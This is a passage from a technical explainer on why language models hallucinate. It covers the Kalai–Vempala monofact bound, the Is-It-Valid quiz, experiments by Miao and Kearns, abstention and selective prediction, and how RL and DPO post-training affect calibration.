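Assuming error-free data favors the model, since errors in the training text would give it more falsehoods to repeat. Kalai and Vempala call regularity the most important condition, and real facts often violate it slightly. If the model learns where someone had lunch on Tuesday, it can rule out every other restaurant for that meal. The theorem still holds with some irregularity. If the most likely unseen statement is at most r times as likely as the average one, the term with the factor of 300 is multiplied by r. But if many people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, r becomes too large for the bound to be useful. A model could then learn their habits and guess correctly, so it would hallucinate less.

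The limit of one fact per document is harder to assess. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when a document contains several facts, in which case their bound would not apply. Real facts also overlap. If Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten at Salumeria.

### How tight the bound is, and which facts it covers

Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. The model memorises the training data. In the lunch example, it picks a seen lunch at random 60 percent of the time and an unseen lunch at random the other 40 percent. It has only two groups, seen and unseen, and the Good-Turing estimate ensures that each gets about the right total. The model would be useless for writing, but it shows that no better general lower bound is possible.

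This model also shows that hallucination need not come from confusion. Its program records which lunches it recalled and which it made up. If it labelled the recalled ones "certainly true" and the others "almost certainly false", its stated confidence would be calibrated, yet it would still make up 40 percent of its lunches. Kalai and Vempala say that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text. This fits evidence that language models carry signals about when they are hallucinating.

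The bound applies separately to each kind of fact, so it predicts different error rates for different kinds. Kalai and colleagues compare several in their 2026 paper. Most country capitals appear many times in the training data, so the bound is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The same goes for Einstein's birthday. But an obituary may be the only page that gives the birth date of someone who was not famous, so the bound predicts that base models will often make such dates up.

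Few references to books and articles should appear only once in the training data, because authors advertise their work on web pages, CVs and publication servers. The theorem therefore gives no reason why models should make up references. Yet made-up references are a notorious problem, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database, which would mean that better models or a lookup tool could fix the problem without loss of calibration.

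The theorem also depends on calibration specifically, because predicting text well does not by itself force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala show this by changing any language model so that it outputs the word "yay" 99 percent of the time and otherwise writes as before. The new model hallucinates less than 1 percent of the time. It is badly calibrated, since hardly anyone writes documents that consist of "yay", but its log loss, the usual measure of prediction, rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little compared with the total for a long document.

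### Writing compared with marking

The 2024 theorem covers models that write without a prompt and does not consider abstention. Prompts can make hallucination more or less likely. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. But a prompt that contains the relevant facts may give the model no need to make anything up.

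Kalai and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 by comparing the task of writing a valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid. V is the set of plausible valid texts, and E is the set of plausible errors. In the judging task, called Is-It-Valid, each example is equally likely to be a real text or an error picked at random from E, and the goal is to tell which it is.

Any language model can take this quiz. It answers "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E| and "error" otherwise. The main result is that, if the training text contains no errors,

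err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own texts that are errors, and err_iiv is the share of quiz questions it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the single-threshold measure of miscalibration, which compares the share of the model's text that lies above 1/|E| with the share of real text that does.

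The proof is short. It deals separately with texts above and below the threshold.

Above the threshold, the model's mistakes in the quiz are errors that it classifies as valid. Each of these errors appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Each one therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The mistakes below the threshold are valid texts that the model rejects. Real texts make up half of the quiz, so the share of real text below the threshold is twice the rate of these mistakes. The share of the model's own text below the threshold must be within δ of this. There are only |V| valid texts, and the model gives each one below the threshold a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's share. The rest of that share must be errors.

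The model that had no information about someone's birthday is a good test of the bound. It gave every date a probability below the threshold, so it answers "error" every time and gets half of the quiz wrong. Since its δ is zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364 = 363/364, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

If the model can tell valid texts from errors perfectly, err_iiv is zero and the bound allows an error rate of zero. That is why pretrained models seldom misspell words. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it can recognise misspellings and avoid writing them.

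A model can fail the quiz for reasons other than not knowing arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The prompt contains the answer, but language models process text in tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, spells the word out and gets it right. Kalai and colleagues treat the error as a case of a poor model, which a better one can fix, and contrast it with questions that no model could answer from its training data.

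### Questions, answers and "I don't know"

The version with prompts has the same form. Each text becomes a prompt with a response, and the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. "I don't know" counts as a valid response.

To recover the earlier result, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of possible ones. The training data contain N questions, some with the correct answer and some with "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N. It plays the role of the monofact rate. With at least 99 percent probability,

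err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364. If N is a billion and the singleton rate is 20 percent, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so a model with a δ of zero must give a wrong date at least 19 percent of the time.

The proof again treats answers missing from the training data as if they were drawn after training, since the model's output cannot depend on answers it has never seen. In the quiz, a correct answer drawn this way looks no different from a random wrong one, so any rule for telling them apart is wrong half of the time on average. The bound doubles this error rate to 1, so every question whose answer is missing from the training data adds its full weight to the bound.

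Kalai and colleagues show that removing errors from the training data and adding plenty of examples of "I don't know" is not enough to prevent hallucination. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, they describe a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as people give that response to that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its δ is zero at every threshold, not only the one used in the theorem.

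But this model abstains when people would, whether or not it knows the answer itself. If people asked for a particular person's birthday give it 90 percent of the time, the model also gives a date 90 percent of the time, even if it has never seen the right one. Examples of abstention in the pretraining text teach the model how often writers don't know something, without teaching it to check its own knowledge.

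A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and no option to abstain. It contains no calibration term:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

C is the smallest number of choices for any question, and opt is the lowest quiz error rate that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. If there are four choices and no such model can do better than chance in the quiz, opt is ½ and the error rate is at least 75 percent, the same as for random guessing. Miscalibration doesn't help here, because the model has to pick an answer and will often be wrong if it can't distinguish the right one. Giving up calibration helps only when a safe response is available instead.

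### Why hallucination is "inevitable" only for base models

Several researchers and journalists have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply in the 2025 paper that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". The model with a database and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, is enough to refute the general claim. Their case for the "only" comes from rearranging the theorem. If a model makes no errors, then

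δ ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E|

On questions whose answers are missing from the training data, err_iiv is high, so a model that never errs must have a large δ. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, so base models make errors on these questions. Post-training can reward something other than matching the text, which allows a model to have a large δ and avoid the errors.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is too broad in concluding that models which do not err must not be calibrated. This follows only if err_iiv is high. A model that has learned every country's capital can tell right answers about capitals from wrong ones, so it can answer all questions about them correctly and still have a δ of zero. For the same reason, base models have to make errors only about things they could not learn. Even where a truthful model must have a large δ, its stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

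### Testing the theory on trained models

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (journal version published February 2026). They created their own training data, so they knew which statements were true and how often each occurred. To vary the monofact rate, they drew the number of times each fact appeared from a Pareto distribution, which makes a few facts very common and most rare.

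The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model was trained on 10,000 facts and then generated 10,000 statements. A bigram model can easily attach the wrong year to a film because it picks the year based on the genre alone.

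As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. This is half of what the theorem would require of a perfectly calibrated model, but these models were not perfectly calibrated, and their miscalibration also grew with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide to how the three quantities should move together rather than testing it strictly, and they found that the exact relationship varied a lot between types of model and data.

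They then raised miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed, by counting the word pairs in some training examples one extra time. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6 percent of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when the monofact rate was high. Counting every example twice changed nothing, because all the probabilities stayed the same.

The second set of experiments used four small transformer models: T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer, and turned them into sentences with four templates. They fine-tuned the models on samples of these biographies with monofact rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. They separately measured how often a model made false statements when writing freely and how often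 it failed to complete a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is".

For their main result, Miao and Kearns trained T5-Small on data with a monofact rate of about 28 percent. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by about 40 percent. Repeating examples adds no information about people missing from the training data. Miao and Kearns think it reduces hallucination by making the model overconfident about the repeated biographies, so that it generates familiar facts more often and guesses less often.

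They report that this did not harm accuracy. The model's answers to prompts did stay about as accurate as they were when the repetition began, but without the repetition they would have continued to improve.

Timing also mattered, and not in the same way for all the models.

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | Little effect on hallucination | Less hallucination | Little effect |
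| GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little effect |

The GPT-2 results matter more for today's chatbots, most of which use the same decoder-only design. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, and early repetition helped them much less than late repetition helped T5-Small. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated examples differently, but they did not test this explanation.

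None of this contradicts the theorem, which sets a minimum hallucination rate that falls as miscalibration rises. A model can always hallucinate more than the minimum, and miscalibration helps only if it moves probability from false statements to true ones. Kalai and colleagues write that the experiments largely corroborate the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. The experiments do support the link to the singleton rate, but the evidence that miscalibration reduces hallucination varies with the model and the timing.

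Lowering a model's hallucination rate can also make its output less varied, as with Model 2, which was always right because it only ever stated factoid A. Miao and Kearns warn that their method may make a model mention the repeated facts too often. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

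Miao and Kearns's verbal definition of calibration does not match the formula they use to measure miscalibration. They call a model calibrated if a share q of the statements to which it gives a probability of about q are true, which is correctness calibration. Their formula is Kalai and Vempala's Mis, which compares the model's probabilities with how often each statement occurs. The two can differ enormously. If there are 10,000 equally common film facts, a model with a Mis of zero may give each one a probability of 0.0001. All of them are true, so by the verbal definition this model would be extremely underconfident. The rise in miscalibration that they measured therefore does not show that the models became worse at judging whether their answers were right.

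Miao and Kearns also did not teach any of these models to abstain. The models hallucinated less by repeating familiar facts more often, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about how learning to say "I don't know" affects a model's calibration.

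## Is a model that says "I don't know" miscalibrated by definition?

Arithmetic can settle much of the question of whether abstention costs calibration, because the answer depends on what one compares the model with.

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper analyses a simple world of birthdays, where the training text answers each question with either the correct date or "I don't know" (IDK). Suppose the text gives the date 90 percent of the time, and 20 percent of questions concern people whose dates the model never saw in training. The results below are derived from the paper's definitions, not from an experiment.

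A base model that fits this text has memorised the birthdays of the familiar people, and it gives the date 90 percent of the time and IDK 10 percent of the time, as the text does. For unfamiliar people it also says IDK 10 percent of the time, but it has to spread the other 90 percent evenly over 365 dates. Only one of those dates is right, so the share of all questions it gets wrong is

0.2 × 0.9 × 364/365 ≈ 0.18

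The model's δ, the single-threshold measure of miscalibration, is zero. Each guessed date has a probability of 0.9/365, or about 0.25 percent, just below the threshold of 1/364, or about 0.27 percent. All the other responses, those about familiar people and the IDKs about unfamiliar ones, are above the threshold. They make up 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the model's output and the same share of the real text.

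If the model instead always says IDK about unfamiliar people, it never makes an error, and all of its output is above the threshold. The share of real text above the threshold is still 0.82, so δ is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. This is the share of questions that people answered with a date the model had no way to learn. For both models, the theorem requires the error rate and δ to add up to at least 0.175. The base model has an error rate of 0.18 and a δ of 0, so eliminating its errors must raise δ by almost as much.

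Other models in the same world show what δ measures.

| Model | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people | Wrong | Coverage | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Date 90%, IDK 10% | Random date 90%, IDK 10% | 18% | 90% | 0 |
| Abstains on unfamiliar people | Date 90%, IDK 10% | IDK | 0% | 72% | 0.18 |
| Answers exactly when it knows | Date | IDK | 0% | 80% | 0.26 |
| Knows every birthday | Date | Correct date | 0% | 100% | 0.10 |
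| Always abstains | IDK | IDK | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

A model that knew every birthday and never abstained would still have a δ of 0.10, because people say "I don't know" one time in ten and the model never does. The model that answers exactly when it knows is more useful than the one that copies people's IDKs about familiar birthdays, but its δ is higher. A model's δ can therefore rise if it abstains either more or less often than people do. Some departures from what people write don't raise δ, such as the base model's random dates, which leave it at zero.

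None of this affects the model's confidence in its own correctness. The abstaining model can attach 100 percent confidence to every date it gives and be right every time. If someone insists on a guess about an unfamiliar person, it can offer a date with an accurate confidence of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about a benchmark that reports calibration error. If a model stated 0 percent confidence in every answer, it could hallucinate on every question and have no calibration error, but it would have the worst possible calibration error if it were always right.

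### Withholding the weakest answers

Take a model that is sometimes wrong even when it is confident. It answers 100 questions, 50 with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.3, of which 15 are right. Its ECE is zero. If it now abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, this happens:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | ECE on answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
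| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains below 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |

Abstention removes 35 errors and leaves correctness calibration intact. Any calibrated model stays calibrated on the questions it answers if it abstains based on its confidence alone. At each confidence level, it keeps either all of its answers or none, so the share of correct answers at the levels it keeps cannot change.

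Researchers call this selective prediction. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes it as a pair of functions, a predictor that produces an answer and a selector that determines whether to release it. Alongside coverage, the paper measures selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. In the example, raising the threshold from zero to 0.5 reduces coverage from 100 to 50 percent and risk from 40 to 10 percent. Researchers usually compare systems by plotting risk against coverage at every threshold. A model that always abstains has zero coverage and no defined risk, so it can't rank best in this comparison.

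Abstaining when confidence is below 0.5 avoids 35 errors but loses 15 correct answers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses one, answering everything scores 20 and abstaining below 0.5 scores 40. If a mistake loses only a quarter of a point, answering everything scores 50 and abstaining below 0.5 scores about 44. The best policy is the rule behind behavioural calibration, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow.

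The loss of correct answers also appears in practice. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent and abstained if they were not. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

A better method of selecting which answers to release can increase coverage and reduce errors at the same time. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) first asked Qwen3-14B, an open model, whether each of its own answers was true, converted its response to a calibrated probability, and released answers above a threshold. Averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, this filter answered 20.2 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and 23.0 percent of the released answers were wrong. They then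 trained a separate selector on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. It raised coverage to 30.9 percent and cut the error rate to 14.5 percent using the same candidate answers. The selector performed poorly on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, where 43 percent of the answers it released were wrong and abstaining every time would have scored better.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model good at choosing which answers to withhold. If a model gave 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.6, and 60 were correct, it would be calibrated, but any confidence threshold would keep all of the answers or none.

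### One bit or a probability

A person who sees only an answer or an abstention learns whether the model's confidence was above the threshold, but not how confident it was. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30 percent chance of developing lung cancer. A prediction of "no cancer" will probably turn out to be right, but a doctor who knew that the risk was 30 percent might treat the patient very differently. A selector that releases only clear-cut predictions would abstain here, so the doctor would not learn the risk.

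The limit comes from using a single threshold. Suppose an examiner asks the same question at every threshold t between 0 and 1, awarding 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a mistake and 0 for abstaining. These scores create the same incentives as the penalty of t/(1 − t). A model with confidence p answers whenever t is below p, so its average score is

∫₀ᵖ (y − t) dt = py − p²/2 = ½[y − (p − y)²]

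where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term in the brackets is the Brier score. For a given answer, then, grading the decision to abstain at every threshold is the same as grading a stated probability by Brier's rule. Moon notes the general fact behind this, which is that proper scoring rules are mixtures of single-threshold scores.

So anyone who varies the threshold can work out a behaviourally calibrated model's probability, although an ordinary user sees its decision at only one threshold. Varying the threshold works only if the model's decisions change with it, and they barely did in the small open models that Moon tested.

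A model can also be cautious without abstaining. If it is unsure of a date but confident of the season, it can say "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and IDK is a "false trichotomy", but they consider it better than a test with no place for IDK.

### How selection distorts calibration scores

In the example with 100 questions, the model decided whether to abstain based on the same confidence used to compute the ECE. If the decision depends on anything else, abstention can raise or lower the ECE, even though the model's confidence in each answer stays the same.

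Suppose a model answers 50 questions about capitals and 50 about birthdays, all with the same confidence, and then starts to abstain on the birthday questions.

| Confidence | Capitals right | Birthdays right | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 70% | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the 80 percent case, abstention hides the overconfident answers, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. In the 70 percent case, the model's underconfidence about capitals had cancelled out its overconfidence about birthdays. Abstaining on birthdays cuts its mistakes from 30 to 5 but raises its ECE from zero to 0.20. Someone who looked only at the ECE would conclude that abstention had damaged the model.

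Real models seem to rely on more than one signal when they abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence and a calibrated confidence computed from their token probabilities both helped predict abstention, and each added information that the other lacked. Stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for the calibrated measure. An ECE computed only on answered questions could therefore change because the mix of those questions changed.

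The remedy is to score confidence before any answers are withheld. Terven and colleagues compared their scoring methods on the same 1,784 candidate answers from TriviaQA, including those the system would have withheld. This is easy when a separate filter decides what to withhold. A model trained to abstain may produce no candidate answer, so researchers have to make it guess. Moon did this by telling models never to abstain, but the new prompt also changed some answers, and comparisons between the models' decisions and their confidence depended on how those cases were handled.

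Selection can also be designed to improve calibration. Fisch and colleagues trained selectors to reject cases where the predictor's probability was likely to be unreliable, rather than cases where the outcome was uncertain. Such a selector would keep a patient with a predicted 30 percent risk if that estimate was reliable. Across image classification and lung cancer tasks, it reduced calibration error on the accepted cases by 18 to 25 percent compared with simpler selectors, such as one that keeps the most confident predictions. Fisch and colleagues also proved that, for any predictor and any required coverage, some selector exists that makes calibration error no worse. Finding that selector is difficult, particularly when the new cases differ from the training data.

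### Changing the text that the model should match

The abstaining model in the birthday world had a δ of 0.18 because it was compared with the original text. A developer who wants abstention can write new training examples in which every question about an unfamiliar person is answered "IDK". Compared with this new text, the same model has a δ of zero.

It can also reach that point through ordinary training. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss as the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up, so a model with a δ above zero can still lower its loss. This holds for any training text, whether from the web or from a developer's list of abstentions. A flexible enough model fitted by cross-entropy to the new examples should therefore become calibrated to them. The theorem also no longer implies that the model must make errors, because the new text contains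 no dates for unfamiliar people, which leaves no valid text for the model to reject by mistake in the Is-It-Valid quiz.

This makes calibration too easy, since almost any behaviour is calibrated to some text. A model that repeats one true sentence forever is calibrated to a book that contains nothing else. Calibration to a chosen text therefore shows only that the model has learned to imitate it. If the developer assigned IDK to half of all questions at random, a calibrated model would abstain on half the birthdays it knew and guess at half of those it didn't, so it would still be wrong on about 10 percent of all questions. The developer has to assign IDK based on what the model itself knows. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can learn this distinction from examples and apply it to new questions.

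### Which definitions make the conflict necessary

Saying "I don't know" (IDK) necessarily conflicts with calibration under definitions that compare the model with its original training text, but only on questions that people answer and the model cannot. These definitions include next-token calibration and both measures of distributional calibration, Mis and δ. If questions about unfamiliar people were always followed by IDK in the original text, a model could give the same answer and remain calibrated.

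A model's measured semantic calibration depends on how the grader treats IDK. Suppose a model says IDK in all 50 samples for half of the questions and is perfectly calibrated on the rest. If the grader treats IDK as an ordinary answer, the model appears 100 percent confident in a response that never matches the reference, and its ECE is 0.5. Excluding abstentions brings its ECE to zero.

Abstention does not conflict with stated confidence, and behavioural calibration requires it. In the birthday example, a behaviourally calibrated model should guess a birthday it doesn't know only if the threshold is below 1/365, meaning the penalty for a mistake is less than 1/364 of a point.

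Researchers disagree about whether text-based definitions of calibration suit a model that answers questions. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that they do not. If a model is 70 percent confident in an answer, calibration means the answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, not that the model should give it 70 percent of the time. Accuracy is highest when the model gives its best answer every time. The paper objects that Kalai and Vempala assume calibration is an appropriate standard for generation. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a more general theoretical work, lists how to define calibration meaningfully for generative models as an open question.

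Kalai and colleagues are therefore right that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, provided that calibration means δ measured against the pretraining text and the model faces questions it could not have learned to answer. This is no reason to expect a model that abstains to misjudge its own chance of being right.

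## Why does pretraining produce calibration, and why does post-training reduce it?

Developers train a base model only to predict text, and calibration comes as a by-product. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70 percent on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60 percent of them. If we group all the other answers together, the model's average log loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60 percent would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training that reduces log loss therefore pushes the model to correct its overconfidence.

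### Why a miscalibrated model can still lower its loss

Kalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to δ, the single-threshold measure of miscalibration. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Multiply the probability of each of these texts by a factor s, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

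L(s) = L(1) − p(A) log s + log(s · p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

The second term is there because a share p(A) of real texts gain the factor s, and the third because every text is divided by the new total. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope is

dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

The size of this slope is δ. If A, the set of texts above the threshold, contains 90 percent of the model's own texts but only 80 percent of real ones, the slope is 0.1, so the loss falls as s drops below 1. The loss is lowest at s = 0.44, where the rescaled model also puts 80 percent of its output in A. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum.

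The argument only works if the model is flexible enough to make the change, or something close to it, and it concerns the loss on new text. A model that trains for too long on a small set of examples can keep lowering its loss on those examples while its loss on new text rises. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident while base language models are not. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, but classifier developers care about the number of errors and often continue training after the loss on new images has begun to rise.

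### From text to answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to semantic calibration, which compares the agreement among a model's sampled answers with how often the most common answer is right. They consider a family of changes to the model that depend on c, the probability of its most common answer to a question. Each change multiplies the probability of every phrasing of that answer by e^τ(c), where τ is any function with values between −1 and 1, and then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. In the opening example, setting τ(0.7) to −0.44 multiplies the probability of each phrasing of the most common answer by 0.64, and rescaling then gives that answer a total probability of 60 percent, down from 70.

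They call a model locally loss-optimal on a set of questions when no change of this kind lowers its average loss there. They prove that this holds exactly when the model is perfectly semantically calibrated on those questions and, more generally, that for any proper scoring rule, a model is close to calibrated if and only if it is close to locally optimal.

The theorem does not show that training finds these improvements. Finding them is hard because a language model writes one token at a time. To answer "Paris" less often, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word onwards. A response that starts with "Paris" has already given that answer, one that starts with "Rome" has ruled it out, and one that starts with "It's" could still give either, so each first word needs a different adjustment. The model can calculate these adjustments only if it can estimate, at every point in the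 response, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". It doesn't need information about whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, once these estimates are available, a small addition to the model is enough to calculate the adjustments.

This leads to their main prediction, that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The prediction also relies on the assumption that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. That assumption has only partial theoretical support, so Nakkiran and colleagues call the whole account a conjectured mechanism.

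They tested it on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to read a school math problem and immediately output the answer the model would eventually give. The models whose adapters did this best were also the best calibrated. The adapters never saw the correct answers, so this test can predict whether a model is calibrated without anyone checking its answers.

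### What a reward for correct answers does

Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions, of which 60 percent have the answer A and 40 percent have the answer B. The model answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With its current mixture of answers, the model averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question. It would average 0.60 if it always answered A, so the reward favors never answering B.

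Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative of this expression to zero:

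π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

In the example, R is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.05, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e⁴, or about 82. The model therefore answers A 98.8 percent of the time, although A is right only 60 percent of the time.

| Penalty weight β | Probability of A | Responses that are right | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 52% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 64.7% | 52.9% | 0.68 |
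| 0.2 | 80.3% | 56.1% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 58.3% | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 98.8% | 59.8% | 1.77 |
| 0 | 100% | 60% | Infinite |

As β falls, the model shifts towards A, which gives it more right answers but makes its probabilities less accurate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe the general problem as a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. The conflict concerns the probabilities with which the model gives its answers. The model could still write that A has a 60 percent chance of being right, because this reward doesn't depend on stated confidence.

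A stronger penalty slows the shift but doesn't remove its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about methods that maximise average reward in general. A weak penalty (small β) may also reduce variety among correct answers. In theory, the best policy keeps the starting model's proportions among responses that earn the same reward, but *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a real model may be unable to represent that policy. A small β then favours models that produce only a few correct responses.

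Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leads to a similar result by a different route. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain that DPO does maximise a likelihood, but it is the likelihood of raters' choices rather than of text. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(β log[r(w)/r(l)])

where r is the new model's probability for a response divided by the starting model's, and σ is the function that converts log odds to a probability. Suppose raters always choose the correct answer, so they prefer A to B 60 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when σ(…) is 0.6, so the odds of A over B have to grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 58, and the probability of A rises from 60 to 98.9 percent. The trained model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, but it is extremely overconfident in A.

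Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models overconfident, because the reward can be a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict uncertain outcomes using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides the scores by their standard deviation. This step made the predictions overconfident, and removing it made them calibrated.

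### The GPT-4 plot

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions with the options A, B, C and D, the model's probabilities matched how often its answers were right before reinforcement learning, but did so much less well afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts as evidence that base models are often calibrated, while post-trained models may not be.

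The result fits the 60/40 example, but it isn't evidence about abstention specifically, because the questions had no "I don't know" option and the charts compare the model before and after a whole programme of training. The charts also don't test the theory of hallucination, because its main theorem concerns δ and its version for multiple-choice questions has no calibration term.

### Comparing base and post-trained models

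Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of semantic calibration, on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step.

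Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier work on multiple-choice questions, though, found that larger base models were better calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

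This comparison can't show which post-training method reduced calibration. A closer comparison uses three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is expected if the loss function matters, since the base and supervised versions were trained only with cross-entropy. But the result comes from a single family of models. Also, the theory only implies that there is no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, not that these methods must destroy it.

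Step-by-step reasoning breaks the simple link between cross-entropy and calibration. The base models that were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems were calibrated when they answered immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration would fail in this case, because a model usually can't predict its own answer before working through the problem.

The theory does not predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident, but counting votes explains the underconfidence. Suppose each sample has a 60 percent chance of reaching the right answer and the wrong answers are scattered. The most common answer among 50 samples will almost always be right, so the model's accuracy is near 100 percent while its confidence is only about 60 percent. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the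 harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Does supervised fine-tuning preserve calibration?

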